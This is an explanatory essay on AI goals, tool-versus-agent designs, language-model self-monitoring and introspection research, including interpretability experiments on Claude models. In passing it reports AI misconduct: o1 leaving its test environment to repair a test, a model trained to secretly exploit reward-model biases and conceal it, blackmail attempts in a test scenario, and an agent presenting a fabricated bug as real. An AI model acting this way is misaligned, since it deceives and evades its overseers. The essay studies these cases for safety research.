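The Scientist AI's answer is a weighted sum over all the theories. *AI Safety* mentions a case in which the Scientist AI checks an agent's proposal to install a software patch. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.7 gives a 1% chance that the patch will crash the system, and a theory with a weight of 0.3 gives a 40% chance. The answer is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.13, or about 13%, whereas a system that used only the theory with the highest weight would answer 1%.

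Separating the world model from the inference machine could also have a practical advantage. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, whereas playing Go well takes a large neural network. If the laws that govern the world are similarly compact, the world model might need relatively little real data, and it could then generate as many practice examples as the inference machine needed. DeepMind's Go programs became superhuman this way, through self-play, but programmers gave them the rules, while the Scientist AI has to discover its theories. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systems that learn their own world model have generally been less successful.

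*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, explains why such a system shouldn't acquire goals by accident. One safeguard is how the system learns from its data. If a web page claims that AI will never surpass humans, the system learns as a fact that someone claimed this, and treats the claim itself as an open question. Similarly, it treats a passage in which somebody longs for power as evidence about that person, which it tries to explain rather than imitate.

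The other safeguard is that training never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer. An older online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, illustrates the risk with a medical AI that chooses its words by their effects. It might tell a patient that he faces a horrible death, because it predicts that he will kill himself in despair and the disease will then be gone. A tool, on this account, works out the answer separately from how people will react to it. The new design requires the same separation in training, where an answer's score depends only on fixed data.

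Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random ones that fit the data about equally well, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that support one another, and that *C* is modest because training contains no signal that favours such answers. The inequality itself is not in much doubt, but whether *R* and *C* would be this small for a real network is an empirical question. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio leads this work, proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

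The Scientist AI is still a plan, so it can't count as an example alongside AlphaZero. Even the step that separates claims from facts exists only as a list of requirements.

If the system worked, it would be an unusual example. It couldn't reflect on its own goals because it would have none, yet it would have to understand people's goals very well to predict what they do. LawZero describes the principle on its page *Recherche* (French for "research"): understanding, "even of arbitrary depth and scope", can be separated from preferring one future to another. Under this principle, the system could lack goals and still be good at thinking about them.

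To predict accurately, the Scientist AI would need a limited self-model, because its forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can cause the failure. The 2025 design avoids this problem by having the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it has no influence. In the 2026 version, the system predicts what would follow if it released a given answer, but those consequences never feed back into its training. It therefore represents its own answers as events in the world, although it has no goal to represent.

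The system's ability to evaluate goals would also be odd. Its designers treat "torture is wrong" as something people say, and they do not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth, if there is any. It could predict very accurately what a thoughtful committee would conclude about a goal without being able to tell whether the committee was right.

A user could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks what an agent with a certain goal would do next and then does it. The result would resemble Armstrong's pair of an oracle and an AI with goal *G*, except that the goal would be written out in the program, where anyone could read it. The Scientist AI could read it too if somebody showed it the code and asked. This combination could have better goal knowledge than AlphaZero or most people.

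### Whether agents will outperform tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agent AIs will outcompete systems like these. A tool AI only computes, and people approve and carry out its recommendations. An agent AI acts by itself, which saves the time people would spend on approval. Gwern also expects it to be more intelligent, because it can learn how to learn and because "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems".

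Choosing its own actions can help a system learn. Suppose a machine is safe up to some unknown temperature, with 1,024 possible cut-offs. A learner that chooses which temperature to test can halve the possibilities each time and find the cut-off in 10 tests. If it instead receives results for random temperatures, it has to wait until it has seen the temperatures just below and just above the cut-off, which usually takes more than a thousand results.

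But the learner in this example doesn't need a goal in the world. Halving the possibilities is a fixed rule that a dozen lines of code could apply. Bengio and colleagues similarly propose to turn a predictor's probabilities into designs for informative experiments. In their 2026 paper, they reply to the worry that agents would outcompete a system like theirs. They propose that separate, auditable code would run searches and call other programs, but only to improve the answer to the current question. This answers the objection that a non-agent can't gather information, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be as good as an agent that learned from its own successes and failures. LawZero itself is now researching agentic extensions.

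Other critics of Gwern expect specialisation, with most of a model's intelligence coming from predicting fixed data and agents forming a thin layer on top. That was a fair description of language models a few years ago. Since then, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to make models reason better, which supports Gwern's view, though pre-training still comes first. Critics also note that spreadsheets and word processors have remained passive for decades without active versions replacing them. However, the dispute is about work such as running a research project, which people don't ask spreadsheets to do.

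*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and it is clever and fast, so the best plan may well begin with "turn this system into an agent and let it carry out the rest". The tool could recommend this without any ambition, because it would only need to estimate correctly that the plan would work. It would have to represent itself as something that could be put to use, but it would not need a view about its own goals, since the goal came with the request.

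*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, claims that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies deliberately make them agentic because customers want it. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a commentary on Drexler's work, warns that anyone who can build safe, general AI out of tools could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent. Drexler accepts that agents matter, and says in a passage quoted there that the importance of concerns about them is "assumed, not debated".

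Gwern may well be right that agents will win most of the competition, but this is weaker evidence for goal reflection than it seems. AlphaZero already has much of what he considers an agent's advantage. It learned by reinforcement from the results of its own play, and nobody approves its moves. It acquired a goal this way and became superhuman without learning anything about that goal. Competition might therefore produce many systems that have goals, while only particular kinds of work, such as planning over many months or choosing a successor, pushed them to examine those goals.

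## Whether reasoning in language models depends on self-monitoring

General language models can solve a problem and also say how sure they are of the answer, so researchers can measure whether the two abilities are correlated. Of the four abilities called reflection, reasoning seems most likely to need self-monitoring, because a system that never notices its errors should struggle with a long proof. If language models reasoned well without self-monitoring, there would be less reason to expect reasoning to require goal reflection. The opposite finding would be less informative, since a system might need to check its work without needing to reflect on its goals.

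### Separating self-monitoring from skill

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) distinguishes two properties of a model's confidence. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time is badly calibrated, but users can often correct this by reading "90%" as "70%". Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and relabelling the confidence levels can't improve it. The studies of brain damage measured this second property in people.

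Comparing the sensitivity of two models is difficult when one is better at the task, because an easier task usually makes it easier to tell good answers from bad ones. Psychologists deal with this by measuring skill and sensitivity on the same scale. Suppose a model has to say whether mathematical claims are true. It accepts a share *H* of the true claims and a share *F* of the false ones. Its skill is

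*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that accepts 84% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones has a *d*′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

The model then states its confidence in each answer. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal reasoner would need for its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's does. The M-ratio is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. If two models both have a *d*′ of 2, but one has a meta-*d*′ of 1.8 and the other 0.6, their M-ratios are 0.9 and 0.3. They judge mathematical claims equally well, but the second is much worse at telling which of its judgements are right.

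Liu and colleagues explain that an M-ratio of 1 means a model's confidence captures all the information behind its answers. A lower ratio means some of that information is lost, and a higher one means the model has further information, as when a person notices a mistake just after answering. They describe work by Cacioli in which models with similar skill had quite different M-ratios, so pairs like the imaginary one exist, though they are less extreme.

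A low M-ratio doesn't show that a model has a separate monitoring system that works badly. *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) simulated observers that used a single mechanism, calculating probabilities, both to choose answers and to rate their confidence. As the observers considered a richer set of possibilities, their confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right, although their accuracy didn't change.

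M-ratios also depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. In one study that Liu and colleagues discuss, models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and over 75% of the ratings fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better M-ratios. Stated confidence produced M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92, while another study, which read confidence from token probabilities, found about 0.85 to 1.05. The two studies used different models, but a gap this large could hide or mimic a real difference between good and bad reasoners. These methods also work best when there are only a few possible answers, so it is hard to calculate an M-ratio for writing proofs.

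### Whether better reasoners monitor themselves better

Liu and colleagues collected several studies in which reasoning ability and self-monitoring didn't improve together. Sha and colleagues found that long chains of thought raised accuracy but could reduce a model's metacognitive sensitivity, which is its ability to tell whether its answer was right. In some families of reasoning models, the smallest model had the highest sensitivity. Training a small model to imitate a large one's chains of thought also reduced the small model's sensitivity. All of these experiments used tasks in which the model manipulates digits, so the results may not apply to mathematics in general.

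Barkan and colleagues asked leading models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. The models predicted better than chance, but those trained to reason at length did no better than the others. The predictions also didn't improve as the models became familiar with the task. Hwang and colleagues found no correlation between models' reasoning ability and how well they estimated the complexity of simple reading comprehension questions.

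Other studies in the same review found that larger models monitor themselves better. However, the studies used different tasks and tested only models with fewer than 9 billion weights or commercial models whose size is secret.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and sensitivity separately. They asked models trivia questions such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answer, so the models couldn't simply look at their answers and defend them. The sensitivity score uses the formula for *d*′, where *H* is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know and *F* is the same share for wrongly answered questions. Unlike the M-ratio, the score isn't corrected for skill.

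| Model | Correct answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 50.4% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 35.7% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 42.9% | 0.20 |

Sensitivity increases with model size in the Qwen family, but it doesn't closely follow accuracy. Gemini answered far more questions correctly than the largest Qwen model but was hardly better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. The published percentages imply that Gemini claimed to know the answers to about 97% of the questions it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong.

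Park and colleagues also trained the smaller models to report more accurately whether they knew an answer. They made many copies of a model with slightly different weights, scored each copy, and moved the original's weights towards those of the better copies. A copy that claimed to know an answer earned 2 points if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. A copy that claimed not to know earned 1 point either way, so it gained nothing by answering wrongly on purpose and saying it didn't know. The sensitivity of the smallest Qwen model rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9%. The next model up in size reached a sensitivity of 1.02, higher than any of the commercial models, although it still got nearly half the questions wrong.

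So self-monitoring can improve a great deal without any improvement in performance on the task itself, at least in a small model. This is better evidence than a comparison between models, because the same model was tested before and after its weights were changed. Most of the gain came from a small share of those changes, so Park and colleagues suggested that a specialised part of the network might be responsible. But the task, recalling where an actor comes from, involves very little reasoning. The experiment also raised the sensitivity of self-monitoring, and lowering it to see whether reasoning got worse would be a more relevant test.

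None of these comparisons rules out the possibility that reasoning needs a minimum of self-monitoring. Any model good enough to be worth testing may already have that minimum, and self-monitoring beyond it may not improve reasoning. The finding that larger models are better at both reasoning and self-monitoring doesn't show that one ability supports the other, since extra size could improve each separately.

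### Information that models have but don't use

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of self-monitoring within a chain of thought. They had models with 7 or 8 billion weights solve mathematics problems step by step, and used another model to judge whether each step was correct. They then tried to predict these judgements from the first model's internal states. One predictor was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For a Qwen model doing school arithmetic, such predictors correlated significantly with the correctness of the steps, but the correlation dropped sharply on harder problems.

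The researchers read these signals from outside, so the result shows that the model contains information about errors, not that it uses that information. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) tested whether models act on such information. Nine models rated their confidence on 100 questions before and after reasoning. In most of them, higher confidence went with higher accuracy. None of the models consistently spent longer on the questions where they had low confidence, as a sensible reasoner would. Anthropic's models wrote shorter chains of thought when they were confident, whereas several models with publicly available weights wrote longer ones.

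Apparently, these models could estimate how likely they were to be right but reasoned without using the estimate to decide how much to think. They therefore do not perform the metareasoning described for ideal agents, in which an agent weighs the value of each further calculation. A model may use some other internal signal to control its reasoning, and the confidence it states when asked may be a by-product.

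### Text that looks like reflection

Reasoning models often write things like "wait, let me check that" in their chains of thought. Experiments that add or remove such text give mixed evidence on whether this apparent self-monitoring is why the models reason well.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered each problem twice, the second time after a sentence telling them to think again. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in mathematics, but by less than half a percentage point on crosswords. It hardly changed on a sliding-block puzzle, which the models almost never solved.

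The improvement in mathematics looks more like the benefit of a second attempt than of self-monitoring. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Combined with the change in accuracy, these counts imply about 322,000 answers in total, of which roughly 104,000 were right at first. Reconsidering therefore corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong. A model that could tell which of its answers were wrong would mostly have left the right ones alone. Accuracy rose because there were about twice as many wrong answers to correct. The model must still have done some real mathematics, because changing a wrong answer at random would rarely produce the right one.

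The same researchers found that models rarely changed direction without prompting, and found no level of uncertainty at which doing so reliably helped.

More reasoning can make models worse at recognising what they can't work out. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested models on a mix of answerable questions and questions that couldn't be answered from the information given. When told to answer immediately, models recognised 77.1% of the unanswerable questions. This fell step by step to 62.1% as the instructions called for more reasoning, while accuracy on the answerable questions stayed close to 82%. Recognising that a question is unanswerable partly depends on understanding it, so the test doesn't measure self-monitoring alone. But the result is consistent with Sha and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning can interfere with self-assessment.

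Cutting out some of the reflection often does little harm. *MetaCtrl* (2026) adds a separate controller that follows a model's reasoning and intervenes to speed it up or stop it. In five example problems, the model without the controller found the solution but kept checking it or exploring alternatives. With the controller, it stopped earlier and still gave the right answer. In other examples, continued reasoning had led the model to a wrong answer, and stopping earlier prevented this. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often either outcome occurs. Liu and colleagues describe a similar method that shortened reasoning by almost 35% with little loss of accuracy.

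These experiments do not show that reasoning needs no monitoring. The text a model can most easily do without is what it writes after finding the solution. The controller also does a kind of monitoring when it decides that the model has done enough, so monitoring has partly moved from the model to another program. Liu and colleagues also mention a study in which training a model to be better at verifying its own work improved its reasoning, which is some evidence that checking helps when it is done well.

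The experiments show that the amount of reflective text a model writes is a poor measure of self-monitoring. A model can write "let me check" without detecting anything, and it might detect an error in its activations that never appears in its text. Determining whether a model monitors itself therefore requires looking inside it.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The most detailed study of this kind is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), by researchers at Anthropic who studied the company's Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal states that a model could put into words, then tested whether it also uses those states to reason silently.

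A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it has an *activation*, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each token it might write next. Researchers can use the same conversion to interpret the activations in the last few layers, but it works poorly in earlier layers, where the model encodes information differently.

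The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates the earlier layers. Suppose that increasing one number in a middle layer by 0.01 raises a certain number in the final layer by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. A Jacobian is a table of such slopes for every pair of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over a thousand texts:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

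Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activation in layer ℓ at token *t*, and *t*′ covers that token and every later one. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*(ℓ) and convert the result into token scores as the model usually does. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out a general tendency to produce a word, whereas a single text might reflect an unusual use of it.

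Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own direction in activation space, and only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for. The J-space never makes up more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and it carries meaningful content only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model until just before the end.

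The J-space can hold thoughts unrelated to what the model is writing. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting, it copied the sentence perfectly while the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

### Changing a silent thought

To show that a model uses the J-space to reason, Gurnee and colleagues changed the contents of that space. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the spider without naming it, and the lens showed "spider". The researchers swapped the amounts of activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

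In 50 prompts that required an unspoken step like this, replacing the step with another produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the step worked in earlier layers than replacing the answer did, as one would expect if the model goes from the animal to the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "ant" already contains a bit of "6", which would mean the researchers were inserting the answer directly.

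Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built a representation of each silent step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28%. This fell to 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space contents at their original values, so most of the outside part's influence had evidently passed through the J-space.

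A model's reports of what it is thinking also depend on the J-space. When the model had to think of an item in a category and then name it, swapping the part of the item's representation inside the J-space for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the part outside the J-space did so 5% of the time. A model therefore uses much the same internal format to think and to report its thoughts.

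### Removing the J-space

In a broader experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every token, across a range of layers, and tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to output, to damage its silent reasoning rather than its output.

With its J-space removed, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive, and find the answer to a question in a passage. But it did much worse at analogies, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, falling well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. On problems with an intermediate step that the model didn't write out, the strongest version of the removal brought accuracy close to zero.

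The model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replace work that the J-space would otherwise do. Similarly, a person who can't keep a number in mind can write it down. This matters for superhuman reasoning because the strongest systems write very long chains of thought, so they may depend less on the J-space than tests without written working suggest.

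The lens also has limits as a tool for studying mathematics. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and swapping small numbers worked poorly. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a way the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict in advance which tasks will need the J-space.

This is still much stronger evidence than a correlation between benchmark scores, because the researchers changed something and reasoning got worse. But they removed a shared store of concepts such as "spider" and "France", almost none of which have to be about the model itself.

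### Signs of self-monitoring in the J-space

Some of the contents do seem to concern the model. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The model usually failed, and the lens showed both the forbidden word and the word "damn". Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers interpret this as a trace of metacognition, but cautiously, because the instruction alone, rather than the failure, might cause the words to appear.

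In another test, they made the model begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected, for instance on whether to put animal welfare before cheap food. The lens showed a capitalised "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been made to choose. Something in the model apparently detected a conflict, but this had little effect on what it wrote, much as stated confidence had little effect on the length of reasoning.

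The base model, which has had pre-training but no later training as an assistant, also has a J-space that affects its output. But "damn" appeared in only 30% of its trials and "fail" words in 17%, and it showed the "BUT" signal much more weakly. The machinery for silent reasoning therefore seems to develop in pre-training, and most of the apparent self-monitoring in later training. This is the best evidence in the study that the two can exist separately, though the base model still showed some signs of self-monitoring and isn't a superhuman reasoner.

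Gurnee and colleagues also found that removing part of the J-space changed how models describe experience. Sonnet 4.5 normally uses sensory, personal language when asked to narrate its stream of consciousness. After the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions from some of its middle layers, it still wrote fluently about itself, but in a flat and mechanical way. Two versions of Opus changed similarly, while random disturbances of the same size had little effect. The removal had the same effect on descriptions of other people, such as someone opening a letter from a long-lost friend, so the J-space seems to supply the material for describing anyone's experience. The result therefore doesn't show that the J-space contains the model's knowledge of itself, since a model could have a rich vocabulary for feelings without knowing anything about its own states.

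A narrower intervention impaired the model's ability to report concepts in its activations but left most text prediction unchanged. Some attention heads specialise in passing J-space contents from one token to another. When researchers planted a concept in the model's activations, the model reported it in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they disabled these heads. Disabling them changed the model's most likely next token at just 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads. But predicting most ordinary text takes little silent reasoning, so this doesn't show that the model could still solve hard problems with these heads disabled.

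### Training a model to reflect without asking it to

If a model reasons with concepts it is ready to talk about, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this using what they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted partly finished tasks to ask Haiku 4.5 a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it to answer by applying principles from Anthropic's document on the values it wants Claude to have. They trained the model only on these answers, not on the tasks themselves.

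The model still behaved more honestly in later tests, where nobody interrupted it and it never wrote out any reflections. One test put it in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug, had secretly created one, and then had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In a second test, where its instructions contained a hidden order to mislead the user, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

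The lens showed that words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the score on the first test rose again to 0.22, close to its original value. On the second test, the score returned only to 0.23, so some of the improvement must have had another cause.

This is the closest the study comes to goal evaluation, because considering whether an action is honest can lead an agent to give up its goal. It shows that concepts used for reflection can influence a model's actions without appearing in its text. But the model learned to apply principles others had chosen, and both tests measured honesty, not reasoning skill. On the fake-bug test, removing the ethical words from the untrained model did not change its score.

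### Dehaene and Naccache's commentary

The study borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main proponents, responded to the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They based their commentary on several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, which ran new experiments in reply.

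They separate two properties that they think a conscious machine would need. Global availability (C1) means that the system can select a piece of information and use it flexibly for many purposes. Self-monitoring (C2) means that it can gather information about itself and include it in its reasoning. They consider the evidence for C1 in Claude clear and describe the traces of C2 as preliminary. They think the base model seems to have C1 without C2, and they call this one of the most arresting results in the paper.

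This is hard to reconcile with Dehaene and Naccache's claim that a system must have a model of its own capacity to route information appropriately, which they count as self-monitoring. If that were so, C1 couldn't work properly without C2. Perhaps the base model routes information less well than the trained one, or perhaps it monitors itself in ways the lens doesn't detect. It would be useful to compare the two models on problems with a silent intermediate step, and to see whether any difference depends on the "damn" and "BUT" signals.

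They suggest testing directly whether the J-space represents confidence, errors and the boundary between what the model knows and what it doesn't. One experiment inspired by the exchange comes fairly close to testing self-control. The model read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. It then had to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept from the earlier part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name it, but made the model fail to avoid it about five times as often. The model evidently needs to represent a concept in order to avoid naming it, though avoiding a word is much simpler than judging one's own reasoning.

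Dehaene and Naccache also point out that activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself in loops, while a language model passes information through its layers once for each token and can send it through again only by writing something and reading it back. They add that Claude has no body and that its weights don't change as a result of a conversation. They expect Claude's representation of itself to be very different from ours, and think it probably lacks any sense of its own continuity. If they are right, Claude has a shared workspace and can reason flexibly with only a minimal self.

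### A shared format and a dependence

These results don't show that reasoning needs reflection. Reasoning and report both use the J-space, and damaging it damages both. But this could happen even if reasoning didn't depend on reflection, because a model could use the same space to reason and to reflect on its goals.

Researchers trained a model to have a secret goal, and it learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI outputs and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in its J-space as it began to answer questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Concepts connected with its goal were therefore available in the format it uses for reasoning. The words never appeared in a similar model without the secret goal, and there is no reason to think that model needed them to multiply.

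Researchers can already remove one subject from the J-space and leave the rest. In a scenario that tempts an AI assistant to blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which reflected the model's suspicion that the situation was a test. The share of its chains of thought that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, which it had never done before the removal, but in most of the others its reasoning still led it to refuse on ethical grounds. Researchers could use the same method to remove only the concepts a model uses for its own goals, or only those it uses to judge its own answers, and then measure how well it does mathematics. If its performance fell much further than it did after removing the same number of unrelated concepts, that would be the first direct evidence that reasoning in a language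 model depends on that kind of reflection.

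## Whether language models can report and weigh their own goals

A language model that says its goal is to be helpful may have some access to its goal, or it may be repeating descriptions of AI systems from its training text. Repeating them would be easy, because the text contains many such descriptions and developers also train their models to describe themselves in particular ways. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual kind of network for language models, only because it was trained to. Liu and colleagues mention a self-awareness benchmark with multiple-choice questions about things like a model's "mission". A model could do well on these by remembering how people describe AI systems, even if its own goal were something else.

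The better experiments therefore give a model a state or preference that no text describes, and check whether the model can report it.

### What counts as introspection

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning the report depends on internal states and couldn't be worked out from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, meaning the report comes from a representation *about* another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal states, but this isn't introspection, because the label is about the review.

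Even privileged access is hard to establish. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model read descriptions of actions, some of them immoral, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. Each description came with a label that depended on the model's activity while reading it. After enough examples, the model could predict the labels of new descriptions, apparently by observing its own activity.

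Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict labels of this kind using only the numbers that the model assigns to each word before any further processing. The classifiers did as well as the model or better, so the model might have been relying only on the sentences. In another test, they used labels based on a pattern of activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model then did little better than it would have by always picking the more common label.

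### Injected concepts

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing a model's activations directly, so that nothing in the input revealed the change. For example, he got a pattern for "dust" by recording a Claude model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

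Lindsey asked a yes-or-no question because the model might have answered an open one correctly without registering the injection. If he had injected "love" and asked what the model was thinking about, it might have begun "I am thinking about" and then said "love" simply because the injection made that word more likely. To say that it detects an injected thought, the model apparently has to register something about its own state. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

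Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The same injections didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

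Training text can't explain the successes, because the prompt was the same with and without an injection. But it may well explain how the model described the injected thoughts. Opus 4.1 compared one about poetry to "a gentle intrusion", and Lindsey warns that such details may be made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns intentions, which are closer to goals. He set the model's answer to an out-of-place word, "bread", and the model then called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. Only the activations differed, so the model must have drawn on some trace of what it had been about to say. This looks like knowledge of an intention, though a very small one, to say a single word. The model is also easy to fool, since it claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

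### Noticing only that something is odd

Every trial in Lindsey's main experiment was either normal or included an injection. A model that noticed only that something was unusual would therefore score as well on detection as one that noticed a change to its activations. To distinguish the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model, at length, that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Only Anthropic can access the Claude models' activations, so Singh and colleagues tested models with publicly available weights instead.

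Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between "injection" and "nothing". But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues also let them answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance, with a bias towards reporting an injection, and Qwen mostly answered "nothing".

Detecting that something is odd wouldn't by itself explain how Opus 4.1 named the right concept, but injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to say the word for it. A mechanism that detects unusual activity, combined with a higher chance of saying "dust", could produce "I detect an injected thought about dust" without the model representing any thought as its own. Consistent with this explanation, Lindsey found that random patterns with no known meaning also led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in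 9 of 100 trials, though they had to be much stronger than the concept injections.

A further experiment by Lindsey gives a partial answer. He injected a concept while models were reading a sentence, and all of them could both copy the sentence correctly and report the concept well above chance. They can therefore distinguish an injected concept from the text, at least when the question tells them which to report. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect. They point out that a model that does monitor its own states might know what a state contains without knowing where it came from, so failing their test is weak evidence of inability.

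*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes stricter controls. When a model reports tampering, the design compares that report with the model's reports after a sham intervention and after a random disturbance of equal impact, and with the judgements of an observer who sees only the model's text. A simple classifier also reads the model's activations, which can show whether the model had the information but failed to report it.

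### Predicting one's own behaviour

Models may be better at predicting their own behavior than at reporting their activations. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces Introspect-Bench, a test with 796 items in four tasks. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

- *Word prediction*: the model predicts a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the reply it would give to a prompt.
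- *Ethical dilemmas*: the model predicts which of two actions it would choose if it could reason first.
- *Prompt reconstruction*: the model sees one of its own answers and picks, from five wordings of a question, the one that produced it.
- *Clues*: the model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of it guesses the word.

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This is decent evidence against the training-text explanation. Different models are trained on much of the same text about AI systems, so if general knowledge of such systems were enough to predict a model's behaviour, other models should predict it equally well.

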